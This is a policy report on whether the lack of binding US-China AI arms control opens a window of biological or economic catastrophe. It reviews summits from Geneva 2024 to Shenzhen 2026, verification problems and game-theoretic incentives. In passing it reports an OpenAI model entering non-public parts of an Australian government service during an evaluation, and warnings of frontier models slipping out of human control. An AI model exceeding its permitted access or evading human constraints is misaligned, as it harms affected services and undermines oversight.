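# The absence of US-China arms control for AI, and whether it opens a period of high risk for biological or economic catastrophe

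## What is the argument, and what would count as arms control for AI?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed to any binding and verifiable limit on the AI that either may build or release. Some historians, former officials and researchers think this is dangerous. They argue that AI is becoming able to help someone start an engineered pandemic or knock out part of the economy, and that the two governments have agreed to nothing that would hinder this. The full claim is that the world has entered a high-risk window, a period in which AI can help cause a catastrophe and neither defences nor agreed limits have caught up.

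Each of the best-known statements of this view makes only part of the argument. They recommend different remedies, and they do not all use "window" in the same sense. "Arms control" also has looser and stricter senses, and whether the United States and China have any for AI depends partly on which sense is used.

### Arms control, and what falls short of it

The most widely used definition dates from 1961, when the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, quotes it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to spend and risk less on the competition, and to keep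 any war as small as possible. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), Schelling argued that preparing for war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can strike bargains that leave both better off, and that these bargains need not reduce the level of armament.

That last point separates arms control from disarmament. Disarmament aims to reduce the number of weapons, while arms control aims to reduce danger. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, notes that supporters of arms control might even accept more of some weapon if it made crises more stable. Larsen also explains that arms control does not need the treaty, inspectors or penalties for cheating that people often associate with it. States can make verbal promises, or take a step alone and hope the other side follows, as Washington and Moscow did with their nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992.

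Krepon's post also revives the strategist Donald Brennan's definition of arms control, which had fallen out of use. Brennan wrote that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing arms policy by more than the risk that the control measures themselves introduce. That test is worth keeping, because an AI agreement could fail it even if both sides complied with the agreement.

In this report, arms control for AI means cooperation between rivals to limit the building, spread or use of a dangerous capability, usually with some way to check compliance, called verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit military AI applications dangerous to public safety, deterrence or the balance of power. That definition is too narrow for the present argument, because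 a terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen would more likely turn to a commercial model than to a military one.

On that definition, a ceiling on the computing power that either country may use to train a single model would count, as would a joint commitment to keep models above some level of danger from the public. A hypothetical rule in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is a borderline case. It would require each country to declare any very large training run in advance and let the other monitor it, which forbids secret runs but caps nothing. Daley calls this warning, "a weaker bargain than a capability cap".

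In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This could count as arms control on Larsen's loosest reading, since it declares a restraint on use. But it doesn't restrict a model that can help design a virus. The argument about pandemics and economic collapse therefore needs the stricter reading, with limits on building or spread that cover civilian models.

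A confidence-building measure asks for less than either. UNODA, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes such measures as planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation and build trust, and calls them voluntary by definition. Hotlines and exchanges of information are standard examples. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the Cold War precedents: the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963, which came into use during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and the agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea. Fujimoto and Benz put the difference plainly. These measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, and arms control does it through agreed limits and reductions. (The border is untidy in practice. UNODA's own list of confidence-building measures includes restrictions on the number of weapons in use.)

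The results of the two governments' 2026 summits, chiefly a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices and advises against an arms-control-style deal. Puscas records the opposite concern from talks on autonomous weapons, where a number of governments insisted that confidence-building should not substitute for binding law.

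### What there is to limit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a large group of mostly Chinese experts with a co-lead from Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability and deliberately sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing used to build it. This definition is sensible but would be awkward to use in a treaty, because a limit on "frontier models" would cover a different set of models every year, and someone would have to test each new model to know whether the limit applied.

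Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models, is easier to monitor. Daley points out that a training cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips, and newer reasoning models can also gain ability from computing done after training, while they work on an answer.

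Open-weight models are an awkward case for arms control because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this release can't be undone, whereas a company can always open a closed model later. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer see who uses them or for what, and users can strip out the safety features. Tse and colleagues also list benefits, such as letting defenders run the models on their own machines to find and fix weaknesses. The largest open models still take a lot of compute and skill to run and adapt, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The timing of an arms control agreement matters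 a great deal, because one signed after a dangerous release could not recall the copies already downloaded.

### The argument, step by step

The argument has six steps when written out as premises and a conclusion. The steps need quite different evidence, and strong evidence for one adds little support for the next.

1. AI is gaining the power to help cause mass harm. Everything hangs on "help". The measure is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other sources available. For biology this calls for trials that compare people with and without AI, at the laboratory bench as well as on paper. For the economy it calls for a believable path to a systemic financial crisis, in which a failure spreads through banks, markets or payment systems until the wider economy suffers. A costly hack would not be enough.

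2. Defences lag behind. The evidence has to cover vaccines, disease surveillance and back-up payment systems as well as the safeguards inside AI models, since any of these could stop an attack.

3. Rivalry discourages restraint. This step needs cases in which a government or company took a risk because of the other side that it would otherwise have declined. Hawkish speeches are weaker evidence, because leaders may cite a rival to defend what they meant to do anyway.

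4. Only the two leading powers can set effective limits. Here the evidence concerns who can train frontier models, how quickly others catch up, and whether one country could do much of the work alone through its own law.

5. They have set none. The diplomatic record settles this, given a definition.

6. So risk is high until they do. This needs an estimate of how likely the catastrophes are, and some reason to think that an agreement would make them less likely.

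The claim that defences lag already has some support. At the launch of the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments, its chair Yoshua Bengio said that the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) summarises the same assessment as finding that technical safeguards are improving but have significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for things like reporting AI incidents and near misses. These findings all concern the governance of AI, so they are weak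 evidence about whether a hospital system could contain an outbreak.

At least one episode suggests that rivalry with China has held back US oversight of AI. In May 2026 President Donald Trump postponed an executive order that would have set up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models before release, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a weaker version on June 2. China may not have been the whole reason, since the order also had opponents at home who dislike regulation on principle.

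The step about the two leading powers looks the weakest as worded. Washington could require tests before release without Beijing's agreement, and Beijing could restrict open-weight releases without Washington's. Rivalry may explain why they don't, but that would show only that they will not act alone, not that they cannot, and a government can change its mind. An agreement between the two may also not be enough, since Daley notes that a real regime would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

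Someone could accept every premise and still think a catastrophe very unlikely in any given year, because something can be "more likely than it need be" and still be unlikely. The conclusion's "until they do" is also too strong. Better defences could end the period of high risk without an agreement, and an agreement that arrived after the dangerous models had spread might not end it.

### Who makes the argument

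The historian Niall Ferguson comes closest to making the whole argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and sees "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. He warns that criminals or rogue regimes might use an unguarded model to devise a lethal disease, or might attack the national payments system, which he thinks is one of the quickest ways to plunge the United States into chaos. He also warns that the AI investment boom might collapse and take the stock market down with it.

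The missing agreement relates differently to each of these dangers. For the disease, Ferguson relies on a conversation with an unnamed technologist, who imagined a "respiratory AIDS", and on the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who fears that someone could stumble into something "10 times worse than Covid". These fears are not evidence that AI would make such a disease easier to create. Bessent also drew the opposite conclusion to Ferguson, that America must win. The payments attack has better support, because the company Anthropic had by then reported that its model Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in a security-focused operating system for 27 years. The investment bust would not require a malicious user. An agreement would affect it only if the race with China drives the spending, and Ferguson's own calculations are about revenue.

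Ferguson also compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He uses the comparison mainly to warn that China, as the weaker party, may fear an American cyberattack and decide to strike first, perhaps through Taiwan, rather than to claim that those years were a period of high risk for everyone. He calls this geopolitical danger the most serious one. The timing of the parallel also fits poorly with the wider argument that the absence of arms control opens a period of high risk. A Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly in 1949, the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years later, and Ferguson himself dates the main arms limitation agreements to the 1970s. If AI followed that course, the worst moment might come after China had caught up.

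Still, he wants arms control soon, in the form of a détente that extends to AI and a regime to stop the most dangerous models from spreading. He thinks that because China is behind, it has more reason to talk now than the Soviets had before they reached parity. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, takes up Ferguson's two races, adds the fear of lethal pathogens and backs a US-China treaty on AI. The columnist also expects that any attempt to regulate the technology will probably fail.

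Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden from 2021 to 2025, gives much of the same list but reaches a different conclusion. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, warns that non-state actors such as terrorist organisations could use AI to make novel bioweapons that evade detection or treatment, and that AI-powered trading could crash a market that lacks adequate firewalls. He presents both dangers as conditional, and does not say that the risk stays high until the two countries sign an agreement. He thinks AI requires "more innovative approaches than arms control", and asks for sustained, senior diplomacy on the risks while both countries go on competing. Sullivan supports the argument's premises about danger and shared interest, but it would be a stretch to cite him for its conclusion.

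The third source, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), does use the word "window", but for an opportunity to act rather than a period of high risk, so it is the easiest to misread. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had a "narrow window of opportunity" to create guidelines against the most dangerous advances and applications. That window stays open while few countries can train the most sophisticated models and before societies build AI into their security. Kissinger and Allison shared the underlying fear of catastrophe, and asked whether small groups might come to produce viruses that kill on a scale once reserved to great powers.

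The period of danger and the opportunity for an agreement can overlap, and for a while they would have to, with dangerous models already in existence and still few enough makers to strike a bargain. The bad outcome is that the opportunity ends before the danger does. If open weights or cheaper training give many more people the same abilities, there may no longer be a small group of governments whose agreement would end the danger.

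Douglas Shaw, Stephen Herzog and William Potter, three specialists in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, are also concerned with timing. Their *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) calls for restraint before a technology is militarised, because restraint becomes harder once models are released and institutions depend on them. They are less alarmed than Ferguson about the immediate threat. They consider it legitimate to fear that a weak group could use AI to jump straight to a weapon, especially in synthetic biology, but they warn against pretending that engineering a pandemic would be easy. Experts also disagree about when the danger is greatest. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence,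 roughly AI that matches people in all areas, or from the race to reach it.

### Why AI is harder to limit than the bomb

Nearly everyone in this debate draws on nuclear history, usually while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. Sullivan gives five reasons why nuclear arms control is a poor model for AI, the first of which is verification. Missiles and warheads have signatures that outsiders can detect, so the parties to a treaty can count them. Algorithms have no comparable signatures, and even someone who has a particular algorithm may not discover everything it can do. Kissinger and Allison had already made much the same point, arguing that arms control developed where each side could see what the other was doing, whereas AI develops in laboratories and in people's heads. Both accounts understate what remains visible, since data centres are large buildings, though counting chips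 falls short of establishing what a model can do.

His next reason is dual use. Nuclear fission also has civilian and military uses, but the line between a power station and a weapon is fairly clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience policing it. With AI there may be no such line, because the same model can speed up medical research and help someone make a poison. Shaw and colleagues draw here on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who hold that two conditions make restraint harder. AI meets both, since its civilian and military uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into both the economy and the armed forces.

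Sullivan's next point is that nuclear talks dealt chiefly with states that threatened other states, while AI adds threats from terrorists, criminals and systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Terrorist groups would not sign an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so it could reach them only indirectly, by restricting what American and Chinese companies train, sell or publish. Kissinger and Allison describe a partial precedent for cooperation on this. Both nuclear superpowers feared what rogue actors in the other's territory might do with a stolen weapon, so they found it worthwhile to tell each other how they secured their arsenals. That exchange worked because each government had physical custody of its own bombs, which neither has over the weights of a model that a company has published.

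The remaining two reasons concern the negotiators' position more than the technology. One is that competing private companies develop AI in the United States, so a deal between governments would have to bind firms that are not part of the negotiations. The other is that nobody knows how far or how fast AI's abilities will grow, whereas a negotiator in the 1970s knew roughly what a warhead did. Nuclear arms control took decades, and Kissinger and Allison add that the pace of AI development makes lengthy negotiations impossible.

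Daley argues that some of the nuclear agreements worked because both sides had accepted rough parity and knew that each could destroy the other. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no such reason to hold back. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opens by arguing that the United States, China and others are investing more and more in AI because it can greatly amplify a state's power.

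For the pandemic half of the argument, biological arms control may be a closer comparison than nuclear arms control, and a less encouraging one. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, as Daley observes, and the plant may hold commercial secrets that its owner has good reason to keep from inspectors. States outlawed biological weapons in a 1972 convention, which still has no effective way to check whether they comply.

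## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

The claim that the United States and China have set no limits on AI is the easiest part of the argument to check, because both governments publish accounts of their meetings. These accounts are short and don't always match. Some of the strongest claims about what the two presidents agreed on come from television interviews and remarks to reporters, so they deserve less weight than a published text.

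### Geneva, Lima and Busan

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, which Biden and Xi had promised at a summit the previous November. According to the Chinese account on gov.cn, the delegations discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it and promote its development. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and still does. Few people had expected the meeting to produce decisions or a joint statement, and it produced neither, as the commentary website China-US Focus noted.

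No second round followed while Biden was president. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments wanted different things from the talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which came to discuss particular risks and included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. Beijing treated the talks more as an important part of the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. MacCarthy and Schonander also think the make-up of the delegations contributed to the stall, and want future ones to pair senior officials with technical experts.

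Another commentary on China-US Focus puts more weight on US technology policy. Washington hoped to keep AI talks separate from its restrictions on Chinese technology. The commentator sees this as engaging China while suppressing it, and argues that it made Beijing less willing to cooperate. These explanations are compatible. If Beijing saw the talks as a sign of how the wider relationship was going, chip controls would have damaged them whoever attended. The American election that November would probably have interrupted the talks anyway.

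Biden and Xi met once more, in Lima on November 16, 2024. The Biden White House reported that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This one-sentence statement remains the most specific restraint on AI in the published record between the two countries. The presidents did not define human control, and a leader who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread radar data would arguably have complied with the statement. Neither country gained the right to inspect the other's launch procedures.

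Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes the outcome as a trade deal. China agreed to halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, drop export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. The meeting probably mattered only indirectly for AI, because a calmer trade dispute made it easier for the presidents to meet three times in 2026.

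### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold government talks about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had gone further in an interview from the summit, saying that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, as CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports. A protocol implies agreed procedures, and neither government has published any.

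The subject next came up in New York on September 20, when Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, for trade talks. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), American officials proposed a dialogue that would also let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry later called this the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. The ministry did not say what the officials had discussed on AI, so outsiders know little about the meeting beyond the American proposal.

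Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments published lists of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while Beijing wrote "in November 2026".

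The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official term for AI since that month, and wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese text still refers to AI. The difference may be cosmetic, but neither passage defines its term, so it is unclear whether the arrangement covers only frontier models or anything someone might call AI.

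China's separate account of the presidents' meeting goes further than the agreed list of results. Lonergan quotes its statements that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". The statement about misuse is the closest the bilateral record comes to addressing the fear of an engineered pandemic, since it would cover a terrorist who wanted a model's help with a pathogen. But Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, makes clear that this was Xi's remark to Trump, and the agreed list commits the governments only to exchange views.

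The visit also produced a promise by the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The announcement did not mention AI, but the memorandum might matter for it because officers may be the ones who have to judge whether an AI system has malfunctioned or an attack has begun.

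### Does the incident channel work?

There is no public evidence that the channel is operating or that anyone has used it. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an "incident" when it announced the agreement. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

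Little had changed by mid-November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent confirmed in a speech on November 10 that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would justify an alert or what should happen after one.

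A recent accident shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was a company's mistake or an American cyberattack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

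A working channel would reduce that danger. It would do much less to prevent a pandemic, because a terrorist's conversation with a model might be discovered only after people had fallen ill, if at all.

Public details of the dialogue's November meeting are just as scarce. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. China's public summary did not include those topics, according to EconoTimes.

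The governments had announced no date for the November exchange as of November 17, and no public report of a meeting separate from the Shenzhen summit had appeared by early December. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the exchange. If so, they have not yet published anything about testing methods.

Mao's answer also suggests that China's foreign ministry does not run the dialogue. The Commerce Ministry's description places it within the trade talks, which Bessent and He lead. This arrangement has an advantage over Geneva because both men are senior and meet regularly, but it also exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes. If the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could end too. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives January 10, 2027 as the truce's expiry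 date, although the presidents have discussed extending it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already described the AI dialogue as part of that relationship.

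Accounts differ on what the two leaders agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Thorbecke, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Nobody has described a specific guardrail, so it is difficult to treat the guardrails as an agreement.

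The most substantial claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

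Bessent's wording also leaves the scope uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". A commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a few minutes is involved, but he has hardly made a decision about each one.

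The understanding, if China confirmed it, would extend the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons and be the broadest restraint the two countries have accepted on the use of AI. For now, the only evidence for it is one official's description of a private conversation. Even a complete and sincere agreement would cover only how armed forces fight.

### Limits, checks and penalties

| Meeting | What the governments published | What officials reported | Limit on AI |
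|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on risks and governance | | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | | On one military use |
| Busan, October 2025 | A trade deal | | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | A coming safety "protocol" | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | | None |
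| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI "always under human control", in China's account | "Guardrails", and human involvement in major military action | On military use, if China confirms it |

Nothing in the table provides for verification or enforcement. Neither government has accepted inspections, a duty to report its training runs, or penalties for violations. They also haven't agreed to any limit on building or spreading AI, so under the stricter definition of arms control, the United States and China have no arms control for AI.

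Lonergan, a scholar of international security, also concluded that the September measures are not a form of arms control. She wrote in early November that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they had no means of enforcement or verification. She argued that it makes more sense to judge them as confidence-building measures.

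Her article came out before Shenzhen, but its conclusion still holds. Bessent described a possible new restraint on use but no way to verify it. Like the 2024 nuclear statement, the restraint does not cover civilian models.

Confidence-building may be a reasonable first step. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides may prefer to start with something easy and build trust from there. If they do, they will leave AI until later.

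### Why neither side has gone further

The Trump administration is reluctant to accept limits mainly because it thinks the United States is winning. At the White House in September, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, a limit on both countries would help the one that is behind.

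Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries were having a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was ahead. After Shenzhen, he added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. By this reasoning, Washington has grounds to talk but little motive to accept a cap, which would give up an advantage while the lead lasts. If the lead shrank, Bessent's stated condition for talking would weaken.

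Another objection is ideological and applies to international rules in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, welcomed diplomacy with China in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This objection is weaker against an agreement with Beijing than against one at the United Nations, because a bilateral treaty need not involve a global body. But it suggests that the administration would resist a proposal for international inspectors.

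China's public position sounds more favourable to limits than that of the United States, which is easy while Washington is refusing them. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports the foreign ministry as saying that China will keep talking to the United States and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China can expect developing countries to support it in a UN process, while bilateral talks leave it alone with a stronger rival. When the United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries in November, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

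Because China is behind in AI, it has reason to want American restraint, but also to distrust any particular bargain. An equal limit set near the level of today's most advanced systems would stop the United States first. A limit on computing power might instead preserve the American lead, because American companies have far more chips. China applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in 2020, when it refused to join talks between the United States and Russia on the grounds that its own arsenal was much smaller. AI is also central to China's economic plans. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, in the translation Lonergan quotes.

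The dispute over chips makes all this worse. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, explains that a licence is now required for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant amounts of computing power. The rule closes a gap that let Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips abroad without importing them. It took effect on November 19, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

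This rule does more to limit what China can build than anything in the diplomatic record. The United States imposes it on a rival and accepts no limit in return, so it isn't arms control. It may also make an agreement harder to reach. The commentator on China-US Focus who blamed technology curbs for the trouble after Geneva would presumably see the rule's timing as another example of the United States holding talks with China while suppressing it. An American official could reply that the controls give Washington something to trade, but the administration has not offered to trade them. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that access to remote computing "has been curtailed" and presented this as the right policy.

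An essay published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, suggests that the Chinese government is interested in more than catching up. The essay, on the practical challenges of governing AI around the world, warned of signs that frontier models were already slipping out of human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), knew of no stronger language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet of such authority.

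The essay is evidence that party officials may now discuss extinction in public as a serious possibility. It does not show whether Xi would accept limits on Chinese laboratories because of that possibility, and a journal article does not commit him to any. The essay could also serve as an argument aimed at the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. Lonergan observes that China considers AI a danger to the security of the regime and the party as well as to international security. The two governments may therefore both be sincere about the risks of AI but have somewhat different risks in mind. Their concerns overlap most on loss of human control and misuse by non-state actors, the subjects that matter most for the pandemic argument.

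### What wider agreements cover

International talks about AI have gone furthest on its military uses. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles on matters such as legal review, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China did not.

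The two countries have moved away from even this kind of text at a parallel series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Both endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. The United States supported a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither signed the final declaration at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. These refusals are more significant because none of the documents was binding, so signing would have committed the countries to very little.

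On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to prepare a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process ending in a nonbinding agreement. A good text might eventually reinforce Bessent's unwritten understanding on human involvement. But rules on autonomous weapons would not cover a model that explains how to grow a virus or a trading program that helps to crash a market.

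The United Nations also has a civilian track on AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. These bodies can discuss frontier models but can't set limits on them, and they are unlikely to gain that power soon because the Trump administration is hostile to global governance. Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20, a more obvious place to discuss financial risk, to stay out of governing AI.

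The United States and China were among the governments that adopted the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. Of the agreements discussed here, it comes closest to addressing the risk of a pandemic. It dealt specifically with frontier AI and named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas where misuse or loss of control was a particular concern. The signatories promised to identify these risks together and to develop policies in response, but each country could decide what its own policies would be. The declaration made no provision for a financial crisis.

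## Does competition without limits make both countries take more risk?

The case for arms control depends on the assumption that neither country has enough reason of its own to be careful. If the United States holds back a dangerous model, it alone loses time and ground, but it shares the benefit, a lower chance of a pandemic or a financial collapse, with China and the rest of the world. China faces the same problem. Each country therefore tends to be less careful than would be best for both countries together.

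### A worked example

Suppose that a country loses 3 points by being careful, but its caution makes both countries safer, which is worth 2 points to each. If both are careful, each gains 4 points of safety, loses 3 and ends up with 1. If both race, each ends up with 0. If only one is careful, it gains 2 points, loses 3 and ends up with −1, while its rival gains 2 and loses nothing.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. A country gets 2 points instead of 1 if its rival is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival races. So both countries race, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, because a country that was certain its rival would be careful would still gain by racing. An agreement would need a penalty for cheating worth more than 1 point, and a good chance of catching the cheat.

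The problem changes if most of the benefit of caution comes only when both countries are careful. This may be true of bioterrorism, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one careless developer. Suppose that caution by one country is worth 1 point to each country, and caution by both is worth 5.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Problem of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1 each | 2 each |
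| One careful, one racing | −1 for the careful country, 2 for the other | −2 for the careful country, 1 for the other |
| Both racing | 0 each | 0 each |

In the right-hand column, a country does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is being careful or racing. With these numbers, caution becomes the better choice once a country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Confidence-building measures could then help even without penalties, provided each side learned something from them about the other's precautions, but it would learn rather little from a channel for reporting accidents.

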